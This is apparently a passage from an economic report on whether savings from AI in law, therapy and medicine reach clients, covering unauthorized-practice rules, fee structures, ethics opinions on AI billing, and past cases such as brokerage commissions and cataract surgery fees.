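Each US state defines the offence of unauthorized practice of law, which means doing legal work without a law licence. Legal work here roughly means applying legal knowledge to a particular person's situation. Publishing a guide to divorce is legal, but telling a reader which form to file and what to write in it may not be. Some states treat the offence as a felony.

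A chatbot that answers questions about a user's own dispute seems to do exactly what these laws forbid, but it is unclear whether the laws apply to it. Some legal researchers say that software is not a "person" capable of legal judgment, or that it only gives information, as a court's paper guide does. The New York bar association has warned that chatbots "now hover on the line of unauthorized practice of law."

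That uncertainty has not stopped people from asking general-purpose chatbots legal questions. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to sell or give away a tool built for a particular legal problem, because they are easy to identify and sue.

LegalZoom, a company that prepares legal documents online, has faced this risk. In 2011 customers in Missouri sued it for practising law without a licence. The court refused to dismiss the case, and LegalZoom agreed to compensate the customers and change its business. In 2015 LegalZoom and the North Carolina State Bar agreed to a court judgment that set conditions on how the company could operate. Trademark lawyers in California sued it in 2017, and a customer in New Jersey brought a class action in 2024. LegalZoom survived, but the lawsuits and changes to its product cost money, and a small competitor might not have lasted.

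Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to offer something much simpler. More than 70% of Americans sued over debts lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York has a tick-box form for responding, but it lists defences such as "laches", which means that the other side waited too long to sue. Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to rule that the constitutional right to free speech protected them. A judge agreed, but an appeals court threw out the order because the judge had applied the wrong legal test. Curl and colleagues (February 2026) described Upsolve as no longer protected.

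AI could give the same help to far more people at almost no cost. There is no good substitute at present, because few people will pay a lawyer $1,000 to fight a claim for a $1,000 debt. In cases like this, the law does more harm by leaving people without help than by raising its price.

Unauthorized-practice law has a less direct effect on the price a law firm's existing clients pay. A licensed lawyer can still use AI to draft a will in a quarter of the time, but the law can protect the lawyer's fee by keeping out companies that would sell wills themselves.

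States have begun to loosen these rules. Seven have created a new kind of legal provider with less training than a lawyer, and another ten are considering it. Joseph Avery and co-authors would go further and let anyone, including companies that offer AI, provide any legal service except representing a client in court. Only licensed lawyers could call themselves lawyers, and clients could sue any provider for negligence.

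Arizona has abolished its restrictions on law firm ownership and fee-sharing. Utah has set up a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which firms can apply for exemptions from ownership rules and unauthorized-practice law.

| Firms authorized under the reforms | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 19 | 136 |
| Utah | 39 | 11 |

The numbers diverged because the Utah Supreme Court tightened the conditions for taking part, while Arizona's kept its rules. Lawyers and business groups had petitioned both courts to restrict the reforms. Utah had little evidence of harm to justify the change, since the state office that runs the sandbox had received only 20 complaints in total. Critics also worry about private equity ownership and investors who finance mass injury claims, and complaints from individual clients might not reveal problems with either.

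The figures are counts of firms, so they do not show whether clients in Arizona now pay less. Some of the new firms may compete on price for ordinary clients, and others may mainly bring new investors into profitable injury cases.

### AI in prescribing and therapy

States have both loosened and tightened their rules on AI in health care. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Also in 2025, Nevada barred companies from offering AI as a provider of mental health care.

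Both laws address a real danger, since a person in crisis may struggle to notice poor advice. They also rule out the cheapest form of the service. A therapist in Illinois can use AI to save time on notes but must still spend the hour with the client, which is most of what the client pays for.

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot of looser rules, in which software from a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. It covered about 190 common medicines, but not drugs for pain and attention disorders. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Doctronic set a fee of $4 per renewal, far less than a doctor's visit, and took out malpractice insurance for the software. The pilot therefore replaced the named doctor with an insured company, much as Indecon had suggested for Irish dentistry.

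Prescription renewals are well suited to a low price because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, leaving little judgment to pay for. Whoever decides on a new prescription takes on more risk, which the fee would have to cover.

### Would repeal alone bring prices down?

If a state abolished its limits on who may sell legal work, the premium that a licence adds would disappear. That would lower prices once, and perhaps not by much. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing raises wages by 15% on average, so removing the premium would cut pay by 13%. If pay makes up 60% of a fee, the fee would fall by about 8%. The figure for lawyers could be higher or lower, since the average comes from other occupations. By comparison, an AI saving worth a fifth of the fee would lower the fee by 20% if the client received the whole saving.

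The premium does not show whether clients receive that saving. A licence could account for $100 of a $600 fee for years, and competition among licensed firms could still bring the fee down to $400 after AI cut their costs by $200. The licensing studies compared prices under different rules, but none measured how prices changed under each set of rules when costs fell.

Licensed professionals can compete hard with each other. Only solicitors could do conveyancing in Queensland, Australia, but Byrne and Mortensen object to calling this a "monopoly" because more than 1,300 practices were free to offer the service. Professions have trouble holding prices up even when they try. When the Law Society of Scotland recommended a scale of conveyancing fees in 1984, more than 40% of the solicitors in one sample charged less. Many solicitors refused to take part in the study, so the true share could be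 different.

Clients also have to notice the cheaper seller. *Legal services and regulation in a modern market place* (2016), by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, reports that only 22% of consumers had compared two or more providers before choosing a legal adviser. Most relied on recommendations. As a result, new kinds of firm found it hard to gain ground, even though England and Wales had allowed nonlawyers to own law firms for several years.

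Legal Futures' *Shop nationally for cheaper legal fees, LSB tells consumers* covers the third official price survey, which found that handling the sale of a house cost an average of £923 in London and £596 from a provider in the north of England. Clients could have shopped across the country, since much of a conveyancer's work needs no meeting. Yet the range of prices had not narrowed since the earlier surveys, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation. Firms offering fixed fees were 35% cheaper on average, which was one of the few clear patterns.

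Research on advertising supports the idea that information affects prices. Some US states once banned advertisements for spectacles, and the economist Lee Benham compared prices across states in a 1972 study. People paid about $33 on average where the ban was complete and about $26 where there were no restrictions. Stephen and Love found that most later studies of professional advertising had similar results. Law firms that advertised generally charged less, and for some services every firm in an area charged less when more of them advertised. The evidence on quality was mixed.

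Price advertising suits spectacles better than legal advice, because a shop can print a price and the buyer can see whether the lenses work. When English solicitors gained the right to advertise, 46% of firms did so within two years, but only 2% advertised a price, and by 1992 only 4% did. Ending the ban produced little of the price information that would have helped clients most, perhaps because professionals fear that a low advertised price will suggest poor work.

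Repeal would therefore probably do most for people who now go without legal help, such as defendants in debt cases, and for clients buying standard services whose prices they can compare. Large companies would gain less. They buy legal work often enough to judge it better than first-time clients can, and they can already choose among many licensed firms, so if AI savings don't reach them, licences are unlikely to be the main reason.

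## How the form of the fee decides who gains from saved time

A company that can choose among many licensed law firms may still gain nothing from the time those firms save, because the gain also depends on what the company has agreed to pay for. Clients pay some lawyers by the hour, others a fixed price for the job, and others a contingency fee, which is a share of what the client wins. Doctors mostly bill from a fee schedule, which is a price list set by an insurer or government.

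### One job under different fees

Suppose a job takes ten hours at $600 an hour, and AI cuts it to six. The table shows the new bill under each kind of fee, assuming each bill was $6,000 before.

| Fee | Bill after AI | Seller's income per hour worked | Who can see the saved hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, rate stays at $600 | $3,600 | $600 | Seller and client |
| Hourly, rate rises to $1,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 | Seller and client |
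| Fixed fee for the job | $6,000 until the next negotiation | $1,000 | Seller |
| Contingency fee (a third of an $18,000 settlement) | $6,000 | $1,000 | Seller |
| Fee schedule | $6,000 until the payer revises it | $1,000 | Seller |

At an unchanged hourly rate, the client saves $2,400. The invoice lists the hours, so the client can see the saving if they know the job used to take ten. Whether the firm wants to use AI depends on how much other work it has. A fully booked firm sells the four freed hours to someone else and earns the same as before, while a firm short of work loses $2,400. The software costs little by comparison. Bloomberg Government quotes an estimate of $50 to $350 per lawyer per month, and $350 is about 35 minutes of billing at $600 an hour.

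To bring the bill back to $6,000, the firm has to raise its rate by 67%. In general, a firm that cuts its hours by a fraction *s* must raise its rate by *s*/(1 − *s*) to earn the same income from a job. It must double its rate if AI halves the hours, and charge five times as much if AI saves 80% of them. Clients are unlikely to accept such increases at once. The rates clients agreed to pay rose by an average of 7.3% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026). At that pace, the $600 rate would take a little over seven years to reach $1,000, and some of the increase would have happened without AI.

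With a fixed fee, the firm has a strong reason to use AI, because its income from each hour rises from $600 to $1,000. The client receives no record of the hours and may never learn that the job now takes less time. If the client sends the firm 20 such jobs a year under a three-year contract, the firm saves 240 hours, worth $144,000 at the old rate, before the two sides renegotiate the price.

Lawyers who work for a contingency fee have the same reason to save time, and they face even less pressure to share the saving, since a person injured in an accident seldom hires such a lawyer twice. But AI could help people with smaller claims find a lawyer, even if the lawyer's percentage of the settlement never changes. If a lawyer wants at least $600 an hour and the fee is a third of the settlement, a ten-hour case is worth taking only if it will settle for $18,000 or more. If AI cuts the work to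 six hours, $10,800 is enough. Both figures ignore the risk of losing.

A clinic that bills from a fee schedule also keeps the benefit of the time it saves. The insurer or government sees which services the clinic provided but not how long they took, so the price stays the same until the payer revises the schedule.

### Why the billable hour can favour clients

Hourly billing goes back to 1913, when Reginald Heber Smith of the Boston Legal Aid Society had lawyers record their time in six-minute units to make them more efficient. Between 1950 and 1970, with encouragement from the American Bar Association, it replaced fixed and contingency fees as the main way private US firms charged clients (Stashenko, 2026, *The billable hour is not dead, but AI is chipping away*). It has a poor reputation, and in 1996 Chief Justice William Rehnquist complained that it "rewards inefficiency". At the same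 hourly rate, a lawyer who takes 120 hours over a case earns three times as much as one who resolves it in 40.

Yet hourly billing is the only arrangement in the table that lowers the client's bill without renegotiation. This is consistent with Rehnquist's criticism, which was about the incentive to save time, because the table shows what happens once the firm has saved it. A firm that bills by the hour has little to gain from working faster, but if it does so and keeps its rate, the client receives the whole saving.

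The client can lose some of that saving even if the hourly rate stays the same. Norton Rose Fulbright told Bloomberg Government that it expects lawyers to put the time they save into other clients' work or into "higher-value strategic work on the same matter". The client is billed for extra work on the same matter, so the bill falls by less than $2,400.

Firms also write off hours that they doubt the client will pay for. According to Thomson Reuters, firms collect only 85.6% of the value of the work that associates, their junior lawyers, record. If a client would have paid for only eight and a half of the ten hours, AI can save the first hour and a half without reducing the firm's income or the client's bill. This gives hourly firms a reason to adopt AI after all, and it may partly explain the results of a Best Law Firms survey of nearly 5,000 US firms. Brown (2025), in *Law Firms Embrace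 AFAs, But Clients Want More Flexibility*, reports that 58% saw no effect of AI on billing, 23% had become more efficient without billing fewer hours, and 19% billed fewer.

Firms that use AI do not seem to be losing money overall. In Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026), revenue per lawyer was 8.1% higher at firms using Clio's AI than at comparable firms without it. But Clio sells the software, and the AI may not have caused the difference, since growing firms may be more likely to buy it.

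Hourly invoices list tasks, so clients can also refuse to pay for particular ones, which they can't do under a fixed fee. According to Above the Law's *The Gap Is Closing*, Meta reserves the right to reject charges for work it believes AI could have done, such as summarising a deposition (a witness's sworn statement before trial).

### What lawyers may charge for

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' use of generative AI. The committee concluded that lawyers who bill by the hour must charge for the time they actually spent. A lawyer who produces a draft with AI in 15 minutes may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent checking the result. According to Stashenko's summary, firms may not charge clients for AI subscriptions without their consent, or for the time lawyers spend learning to use the software unless the client asked for it.

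The ABA's opinions are advisory, and each state regulates its own lawyers, but states have mostly agreed about hourly fees. In *Opinion 705* (2025), the State Bar of Texas' ethics committee told lawyers not to charge for time AI had "saved". It quoted the District of Columbia's bar, which holds that the client must get the benefit of a lawyer's efficiency under an hourly agreement.

In the example, the firm must therefore bill six hours. It may still ask for $1,000 an hour in its next agreement, as long as the fee is reasonable. The rules on hours protect a client from a false invoice but do little to limit the price.

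The ABA committee was stricter about flat fees than many lawyers expected. It wrote that charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable if AI lets a lawyer finish much faster. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* accepts the rule on hourly fees but argues that the opinion "goes astray" on flat ones, and a commentary published by Thomson Reuters also finds the opinion's treatment of fees troubling.

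Virginia has since taken the opposite position. The Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), which the state's Supreme Court approved that November, concluded that charging the same non-hourly fee with AI as without it is not unreasonable in itself. Time is only one factor in whether a fee is reasonable, and a job may even require more skill, because the lawyer has to direct the AI and catch its errors. The bar expects that market rates may fall as lawyers become more efficient, but it does not think ethics rules should force lawyers to give up the gain while clients still get value from the work. Lawyers must explain the basis of the fee, and the bar notes that clients may need more explanation when the work takes much less time.

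The Virginia approach keeps the main advantage of a fixed fee, which is that it gives lawyers a reason to work faster. If they had to cut the fee in proportion to the hours they saved, it would become an hourly fee and they would lose that reason. But under this approach, how much of the saving clients get depends on competition. The bar's argument about rising skill will also be weak for jobs where checking takes a few minutes.

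The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises lawyers to treat general AI subscriptions as overhead, like a library. They may pass on the cost of a tool bought for one case, but without a markup unless the client agrees in writing. For predictable jobs, the guidance suggests, but does not require, flat fees at competitive rates that reflect the time saved.

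### How common each kind of fee is

Large companies still pay US law firms mostly by the hour. Thomson Reuters puts the hourly share of this spending at 90%, based on data from the software it sells to companies for tracking legal bills. LexisNexis' *2026 Trends Report* (2026), which uses invoices that companies paid for work done in 2025, puts average use of alternative fees at 8.3%. Such fees were much more common in employment work (27% of matters) and intellectual property (22%).

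Law firms give somewhat higher figures. *These Am Law Firms Lead the Way on AFAs* (Maloney, 2026) uses Law.com's survey of the 200 US firms with the highest revenue, and reports that alternative fees brought in an average of 16–17% of revenue throughout the 2020s, both before and after generative AI arrived. A few firms are far above that, including Chapman & Cutler at 55% and DLA Piper at 41%. Kirkland & Ellis, the largest firm in the world by revenue, now gets about 30% of its litigation revenue this way, up from what one of its partners called a "modest" amount five years ago.

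Figures on "alternative" fees are hard to interpret because the term covers more than fixed fees. In the Best Law Firms survey, 72% of firms offered some alternative fee. Of those, 73% offered flat fees and 62% contingency fees, but 55% counted a blended rate as an alternative. A blended rate is a single hourly rate for every lawyer on the case, so saved hours still lower the bill.

Small firms are moving away from hourly billing faster. The share of solo lawyers who bill only by the hour fell from 55% in 2019 to 50%, and the share of small firms from 53% to 43%, according to Clio's figures in Law360 Canada. In the UK and Ireland, fixed or flat fees account for 53% of matters and hourly billing for 32%, according to Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026), an article promoting a software vendor's research. The UK and Ireland figures count matters, and a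 firm may handle many cheap standard jobs for each expensive dispute, so the shares of revenue could be quite different.

Clients ask for alternative fees more often than they use them. BigHand, which sells software to law firms, surveyed more than 800 finance and legal staff at large firms in North America, the UK and Ireland, and 47% of firms reported that demand for such fees had grown. ABA Journal's *Firms may have to embrace changes in billing methods to succeed* reports that BigHand's president told Law.com it "remains to be seen" whether firms are using them more. Everlaw's *In-House Teams Turn to GenAI for Efficiency* reports that 61% of in-house staff were ready to push for new ways of pricing, based on a 2025 survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel and Everlaw, another software company. Only 6% in that survey had seen alternative pricing linked to their law firms' use of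 AI, according to Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms*. The consultancy LawVision found that 11 of 75 law firms had meaningfully changed their pricing because of AI.

Thomson Reuters describes a standoff in which clients want firms to propose new fees, while firms complain that clients convert every proposal back into hours. In the example, a client's purchasing department would divide a $6,000 fixed fee by six hours and treat the resulting $1,000 an hour as a 67% increase over the $600 rate. If the client then insists on $3,600, the firm has taken on the risk of a fixed price and earns nothing extra for working faster.

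### Whether fixed fees are the cure

Ken Callander, a consultant who advises companies on what to pay outside lawyers, argues in *The Gap Is Closing* that fixed fees for defined pieces of work solve the problem. He says the firm then has a reason to use AI, nobody needs to argue about how many hours the work took, and the client's total legal spending typically falls by 20–50%, though he cites no data for that figure. Clio recommends the same fees to law firms for nearly the opposite reason. Its *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* argues that flat fees let firms keep the value of their expertise "rather than discounting it every time technology makes them faster".

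Both sides can gain compared with the old $6,000 bill. At a fixed fee of $4,800, the client saves $1,200 and the firm earns $800 an hour. One consultant told Maloney that a firm he had moved to fixed monthly prices for litigation had "dramatically better profits" and happier clients within nine months. But a client who could have bought the same six hours at $600 each overpays by $1,200. The form of the fee does not determine where the price falls between $3,600 and $6,000.

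Competition for the next contract lowers the price. If three firms bid for the renewal and each knows that the job now takes six hours, the price should move towards $3,600. If the client renews with the same firm out of habit, the price can stay at $6,000. Callander's comparison with typesetting supports this. When desktop publishing arrived in the 1980s, the first designers to use it charged the old typesetting prices and made very large profits until their competitors had the same software.

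Competition on price looks weak in much of the legal market. In the Best Law Firms survey, 1.9% of firms named flexible pricing as the strategy that had done the most to win or keep clients, while 56% named better service. Firms could name only their main strategy, so the survey may understate how much price matters, and firms may also misjudge why clients leave.

Fixed fees can strengthen that competition because clients can compare prices for the same job. Hourly rates are harder to compare, since a slow firm charging $400 an hour may cost more in total than a fast one charging $600. That may be partly why firms with fixed fees were cheaper in the English survey of house-sale prices, though cheaper firms may have been more willing to quote a price. A fixed fee for a whole case also protects the client when AI makes extra work easy to produce. In the earlier hypothetical lawsuit, the firm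 would bear the cost of the 30 extra motions.

The drawback of fixed fees comes at renewal, because after a few years the firm has detailed records of how long each job takes and the client has only a list of prices. Clients can reduce this disadvantage by asking firms to keep reporting their hours or by doing some of the same work in-house. KPMG, which does audits itself, had this kind of knowledge when it bargained with its own auditor.

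## What earlier automation did to professional prices

Software and better equipment took over parts of professional work long before generative AI. Four American services have records that go back far enough to show what happened to prices afterwards: share trading, estate agency, tax returns and cataract surgery. Stockbrokers and estate agents are not professionals in quite the sense that doctors are, but they also need a licence, and clients find much of their work hard to judge.

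If the explanations so far are right, savings should reach buyers more often when four conditions hold:

- Entry is open, so a newcomer can start selling the service without years of training.
- Buyers can compare prices for the same job before they choose.
- The person who chooses the seller also bears the cost.
- Buyers can do without the professional, by using software or doing the work themselves.

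Some service prices rise because nobody has automated the work. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why live music keeps getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists now call Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in jobs where output per hour has grown, or the musicians would take those jobs instead.

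Comparing the hours a job takes over time distinguishes cost disease from savings that sellers keep. Suppose pay is the only cost and rises by 50% over 20 years. A job that still takes ten hours will cost 50% more, with no savings for the seller to keep. A job that automation has cut from ten hours to five should cost 25% less, because half the hours at one and a half times the pay is 75% of the old cost. If its price has risen by 50% anyway, cost disease is not the reason.

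### Share trading

Until 1975, American stockbrokers charged fixed commissions, and the stock exchange could expel a broker who charged less. According to Zweig's *The Day Wall Street Changed Forever*, a trade cost the same amount per share whether the customer bought 100 shares or 100,000, and brokers regularly took 2% or more of the trade's value. They therefore earned 1,000 times as much on the larger order, though it took nowhere near 1,000 times the work.

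*Mayday at 50* (Parker, 2025) describes how investing institutions avoided the fixed rates by sending big orders to dealers outside the exchange, who charged much less. These institutions accounted for 31% of the public's trading on the New York Stock Exchange in 1963 and 57% in 1976, so the exchange's members could not ignore them. Congress was preparing to abolish fixed rates by law, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, acted first, deciding in January 1975 to end them from 1 May, according to the SEC Historical Society's *In the Midst of Revolution*.

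Some brokers responded by charging more. Financial History (2025) reports that Merrill Lynch, which sold advice and research along with trades, announced higher commissions. Charles Schwab cut his commissions and offered fewer services, and Muriel Siebert advertised trades at half price. Online brokers undercut the discount firms in the 1990s. In October 2019 Schwab's company lowered its online commission on US shares from $4.95 to zero, and other large brokers did the same within days. The commission on a $5,000 trade had been $100 at the old rate of 2%.

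Trading is not quite free, because brokers now earn money in ways that clients notice less. They keep part of the interest on clients' uninvested cash, and many accept payments from trading firms for sending them orders. The payment on a $5,000 order is tiny compared with a $100 commission, but the lost interest can add up for someone who holds a lot of cash.

Stockbrokers began competing on price about two decades before online trading, so computers alone did not bring commissions down. If the exchange had still fixed commission rates, brokers could presumably have kept the savings from automation, because no one could have undercut them. Brokers still had to register with regulators, but licensing did not prevent the fall because a discount firm could register and then charge whatever it liked.

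The price of carrying out a trade, which is routine work, fell to zero. But investors who want advice from a person still pay for it, often around 1% of their savings every year.

### Estate agents

Buyers once needed an estate agent to find out which homes were for sale, because agents controlled the listings. Since the listings moved online, buyers have done much of the searching themselves, but percentage commissions have hardly changed. Hsieh and Moretti (2003), in *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?*, put the typical rate at 6%, whatever the price of the house. Two decades later, Fortune (2024) gave the usual range as 5–6%. The fee in dollars has often risen with house prices. For example, 6% of a $200,000 house is $12,000, and 5% of a $400,000 house is $20,000.

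Hsieh and Moretti compared real estate agents across cities with different house prices. Selling a $600,000 house takes about as much work as selling a $200,000 one, but at 6% the fee is $36,000 instead of $12,000. Agents in expensive cities still earned about the same real wage as agents elsewhere, because high fees attracted new agents until the extra income was gone. A larger share of workers in those cities were agents, and each agent sold fewer houses per hour worked. With fees three times as high, as in this example, three times as many agents would share the same number of sales.

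Hsieh and Moretti could not completely rule out that agents in expensive cities provided a better service. But they found that buyers there spent only a little longer searching and that houses sold sooner, so each sale probably did not take much more work.

Their study is about house prices, but saving agents time should have the same effect. If online listings halve the hours an agent spends on a sale, selling houses becomes more profitable, more people become agents, and each ends up with fewer sales. Agents then waste the saved time looking for clients. The new agents lower prices only if they compete on price.

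Barwick and Pathak (2015), in *The Costs of Free Entry*, estimated the waste in Greater Boston between 1998 and 2007 by simulating a market with commissions at half their actual level. In the simulation, each agent sold 73% more houses and consumers gained about $2 billion. The simulated number of agents fell by 40% in the published version.

Agents have competed little on price, partly because sellers have usually paid both agents. The seller's agent advertised a share of the commission to whichever agent brought a buyer. Buyers therefore had little reason to look for a cheaper agent, and a seller who offered less risked having agents steer buyers to other houses. In March 2024 the National Association of Realtors, the agents' trade body, agreed to settle lawsuits over this practice. Since that August, it has barred agents from advertising such offers on its listing databases.

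The new rules have changed commissions little so far. According to Redfin's *The Average Buyer's Agent Commission has Risen Slightly Since New NAR Rules* (2025), the average commission for a buyer's agent was 2.36% when the rules took effect and 2.42% a year later. Inman's *Buyer's Agent Commissions Rebound In Wake Of Settlement* (2025) puts it at 2.51% in early 2023. On a $400,000 house, the drop from 2.51% to 2.42% comes to $360. Redfin is a brokerage, and the figures come from sales that involved its own listings, referrals or partner agents.

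Sellers can still agree to pay the buyer's agent, and many do. In Redfin's *Buyer’s Agent Commissions Tick Up to Pre-NAR Settlement Levels*, an agent in Austin explains that buyers in a slow market can walk away from a seller who refuses. Most buyers' agents there were asking for 3%, up from 2.5–2.75% before the settlement. Commissions could still fall when sellers regain bargaining power.

### Tax returns

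Since the 1980s, programs such as TurboTax have let people complete a tax return by answering questions. Americans may prepare their own returns, and most states do not require a licence to prepare someone else's. Roughly half of filers still pay someone to prepare their return.

Those paid preparers have not become cheaper. The National Society of Accountants, a trade body, regularly surveys what local practices charge for an itemized return (one that lists deductions such as mortgage interest separately) together with a state return. The average was $205 in CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Preparation Fees Still Affordable, Says National Society of Accountants* (2008). By 2017 it was $273, according to Accounting Today's *Fee for a 1040 averages $176*. The fee rose 33% while consumer prices rose about 15%.

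Fees for simpler returns, without itemized deductions, rose too, from $159 in 2015 to $176 in 2017. The 2017 fee is about $222 in December 2023 dollars. The personal finance blog Wallet Hacks puts the fee in the society's 2020 survey at $263 in the same dollars. Part of that increase is probably because these returns became harder to prepare. A tax law that took effect in 2018 greatly raised the standard deduction, so many households with complicated finances stopped itemizing and joined the simpler group.

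Tax software may have raised preparers' average fee by taking away their easiest clients. People with one job and no investments risk the least by doing their own tax returns, and those who still pay a preparer are likely to have more complicated finances and to care less about the price. In the model by Zhang, Esposito and Yang, a premium law firm raises its price for the same reason.

Cost disease may also account for some of the rise. A program can add up the figures, but a preparer still has to talk to the client, sort through papers and answer for mistakes. The pay for that time rises as wages rise elsewhere. The surveys record fees but not hours, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from work that software did not automate.

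Tax preparers use software themselves, which must have saved them time, but the way they set fees makes it easy to keep the benefit rather than pass it on to clients. Thomson Reuters' *Steps for increased confidence in pricing* (2025) lists three traditional influences on the price of tax services, which are the client's history with the firm, whether the quote seems competitive with other firms' prices, and how the client perceives the value of the service. The list does not include the cost of preparing the return, though costs can still affect the fee indirectly if a rival with lower costs charges less.

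The gains went to people who stopped using a preparer. Someone who replaces a $273 preparer with a $100 program saves $173, which surveys of preparers' fees do not include. Software has made filing a tax return cheaper, even though hiring a preparer costs more than before.

### Cataract surgery

Surgeons now treat a cataract, a clouded lens in the eye, by replacing it with an artificial lens. *Measuring the Value of Cataract Surgery* (Shapiro, Shapiro and Wilcox, 2001) traced how the treatment became easier. After the Second World War, patients often spent a week in hospital. By 1969 they typically stayed three nights, and by 1985 they went home the same day. In the late 1990s some operations took less than ten minutes, and the study estimated that the surgeon's input had halved since 1969.

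Official statistics missed most of this change. The consumer price index tracked the prices of a hospital room and a doctor's services, but not the fall in how much of each a patient needed. Shapiro and colleagues calculated that an index built this way would have shown the price of cataract treatment rising by more than 9% a year between 1969 and 1994. Once they counted the shorter stays and quicker surgery, the increase was 4.1% a year, below general inflation of 5.7%. Their index combines rough estimates of the inputs with general medical prices, so it is more a measure of what the treatment cost to provide than of what surgeons charged. They note that surgeons' fees had not fallen as much as the work involved.

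Medicare pays for about 80% of US cataract operations and sets the surgeon's fee largely by the operation's length and difficulty. Parke (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2019) explains that surgeons report their times in a survey and a committee of doctors then debates the value. The Florida Society of Ophthalmology's *Cataract surgery to see significant reimbursement reduction* (2012) reports that the average time had fallen by about 30% in eight years, and that Medicare was cutting the fee for 2013 by about 13.5%. The fee therefore fell by less than half as much as the time, partly because it also covers follow-up visits and practice expenses. Parke notes that Medicare still paid more per minute for cataract surgery than for removing a brain tumour.

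The fee for cataract surgery has fallen a long way over four decades. An eye surgeon writing in Ophthalmology Management recalls that surgeons in part of southern California could expect about $1,200 per operation in 1982. By 2023 they received $598, which was 84% less after inflation. The national fee for a routine operation fell from $656 in 2018 to $522 in 2025, according to another article in Ophthalmology Management. It fell again to $463 in 2026, according to *2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Released* from ASCRS, a professional society for cataract surgeons.

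Quicker surgery explains only part of the fall in cataract fees. Medicare's payments to doctors fell by 33% between 2001 and 2026 relative to the cost of running a practice, according to the American Medical Association's *Medicare physician payment continues to fall further behind practice cost inflation* (2026). *Declining Medicare Work Relative Value Unit Reimbursement in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that real payments for ten common orthopaedic operations halved between 2000 and 2025. The Californian surgeon's figures imply only a slightly larger fall for cataract surgery, of 54% between 2000 and 2023. *Doing more for less* reports that fees for hernia repair also fell, although the operation took as long as before.

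Most of the 2026 cut had little to do with speed either. Medicare lowered the points it gives for the surgeon's work by about 2.5%, to allow for efficiency gains, but it lowered the points for practice expenses by 25%. It also pays a separate, larger fee for the operating facility, and that fee rose from $1,214 in 2025 to $1,256 in 2026, according to ASCRS. The two fees together fell from $1,736 to $1,719, so an 11% cut for the surgeon lowered the price of the whole operation by 1%.

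The number of operations rose sharply at first. Among people over 65 in Olmsted County, Minnesota, the rate nearly quadrupled between 1980 and 1994. Shapiro and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to better results and an easier recovery, which made surgery worthwhile for people with milder sight loss. Price can explain only a small part of the growth, because their index fell by only about a tenth relative to general prices between 1979 and 1994. If that county was typical, real spending on the operation per older person more than tripled.

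Later fee cuts did not bring another boom in cataract surgery. *A Quantitative Analysis of the Relationship between Medicare Payment and Service Volume* (Gong, 2015) found that the real fee for routine surgery fell by 14.5% between 2005 and 2009, while the total number of cataract services fell by 2%. The share that surgeons billed as "complex", at a higher fee, rose from 3.2% to 6.7%. Gong compared regions where fees changed by different amounts and estimated that a surgeon facing a 10% cut would recover about a third of the lost income by performing more operations, including more complex ones.

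South Korea had access to the same technology, but the price there went up. *An epidemic of cataract surgery in Korea* reports that the average cost of an operation rose from $887 in 2016 to $1,740 in 2020. Private insurance, which many Koreans hold on top of the national scheme, paid $66 million towards cataract surgery in 2016 and $551 million in 2020. The study estimated that surgeons performed about 129,000 more operations in 2020 than expected.

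### How the cases score

| Case | Open entry | Comparable prices | Chooser bears the cost | Can do without | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading since 1975 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Online commissions fell to zero |
| Estate agents | Yes | Partly | Sellers yes, buyers mostly no | Partly | Percentage barely moved |
| Tax returns | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Preparers' fees rose, software was cheaper |
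| Cataract surgery under Medicare | No | No | Mostly no | No | Surgeon's fee fell by more than half |

Cataract surgery meets none of the conditions, yet the surgeon's fee fell further than any other price in the table except online commissions. The conditions describe ways for many separate buyers to push a price down. Medicare lowered the fee as one very large buyer that pays for most of the operations, sets its own prices and reviews how long operations take. Korea's experience suggests that the technology alone would not have caused this fall.

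Open entry mattered less than one might expect in the three cases without such a buyer. Estate agency has always been open to new entrants, which led to more agents instead of lower fees. Share trading became cheaper, and it differs from estate agency mainly in that investors pay their own broker and can see what rivals charge. English conveyancing and American spectacles also became cheaper when buyers had more choice or better information about prices.

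The freedom to do without the professional seems to matter most. Investors and taxpayers saved money mainly by giving up human help, while brokers who sold advice and accountants who prepared returns could still charge as much as before or more. On this evidence, cheap AI could do a lot for people willing to use it in place of a lawyer or an accountant, and much less for those who still want one.

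Four cases cannot establish any of this. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover only a few. Knowing how a market's prices turned out also makes it easy to see a condition there. Another judge might say that home sellers can do without an agent, since the law allows it, but would then have to explain why so few do. Economists have studied estate agents and cataract surgery closely, but the evidence on preparers' fees comes from a trade body's surveys. Unlike a lawsuit, none of the four services has an opposing side that can use the same tools. Software that searches documents for lawsuits would be a closer precedent, but lawyers and clients still dispute how much it saved.

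## Law: higher rates, more filings and disputed savings

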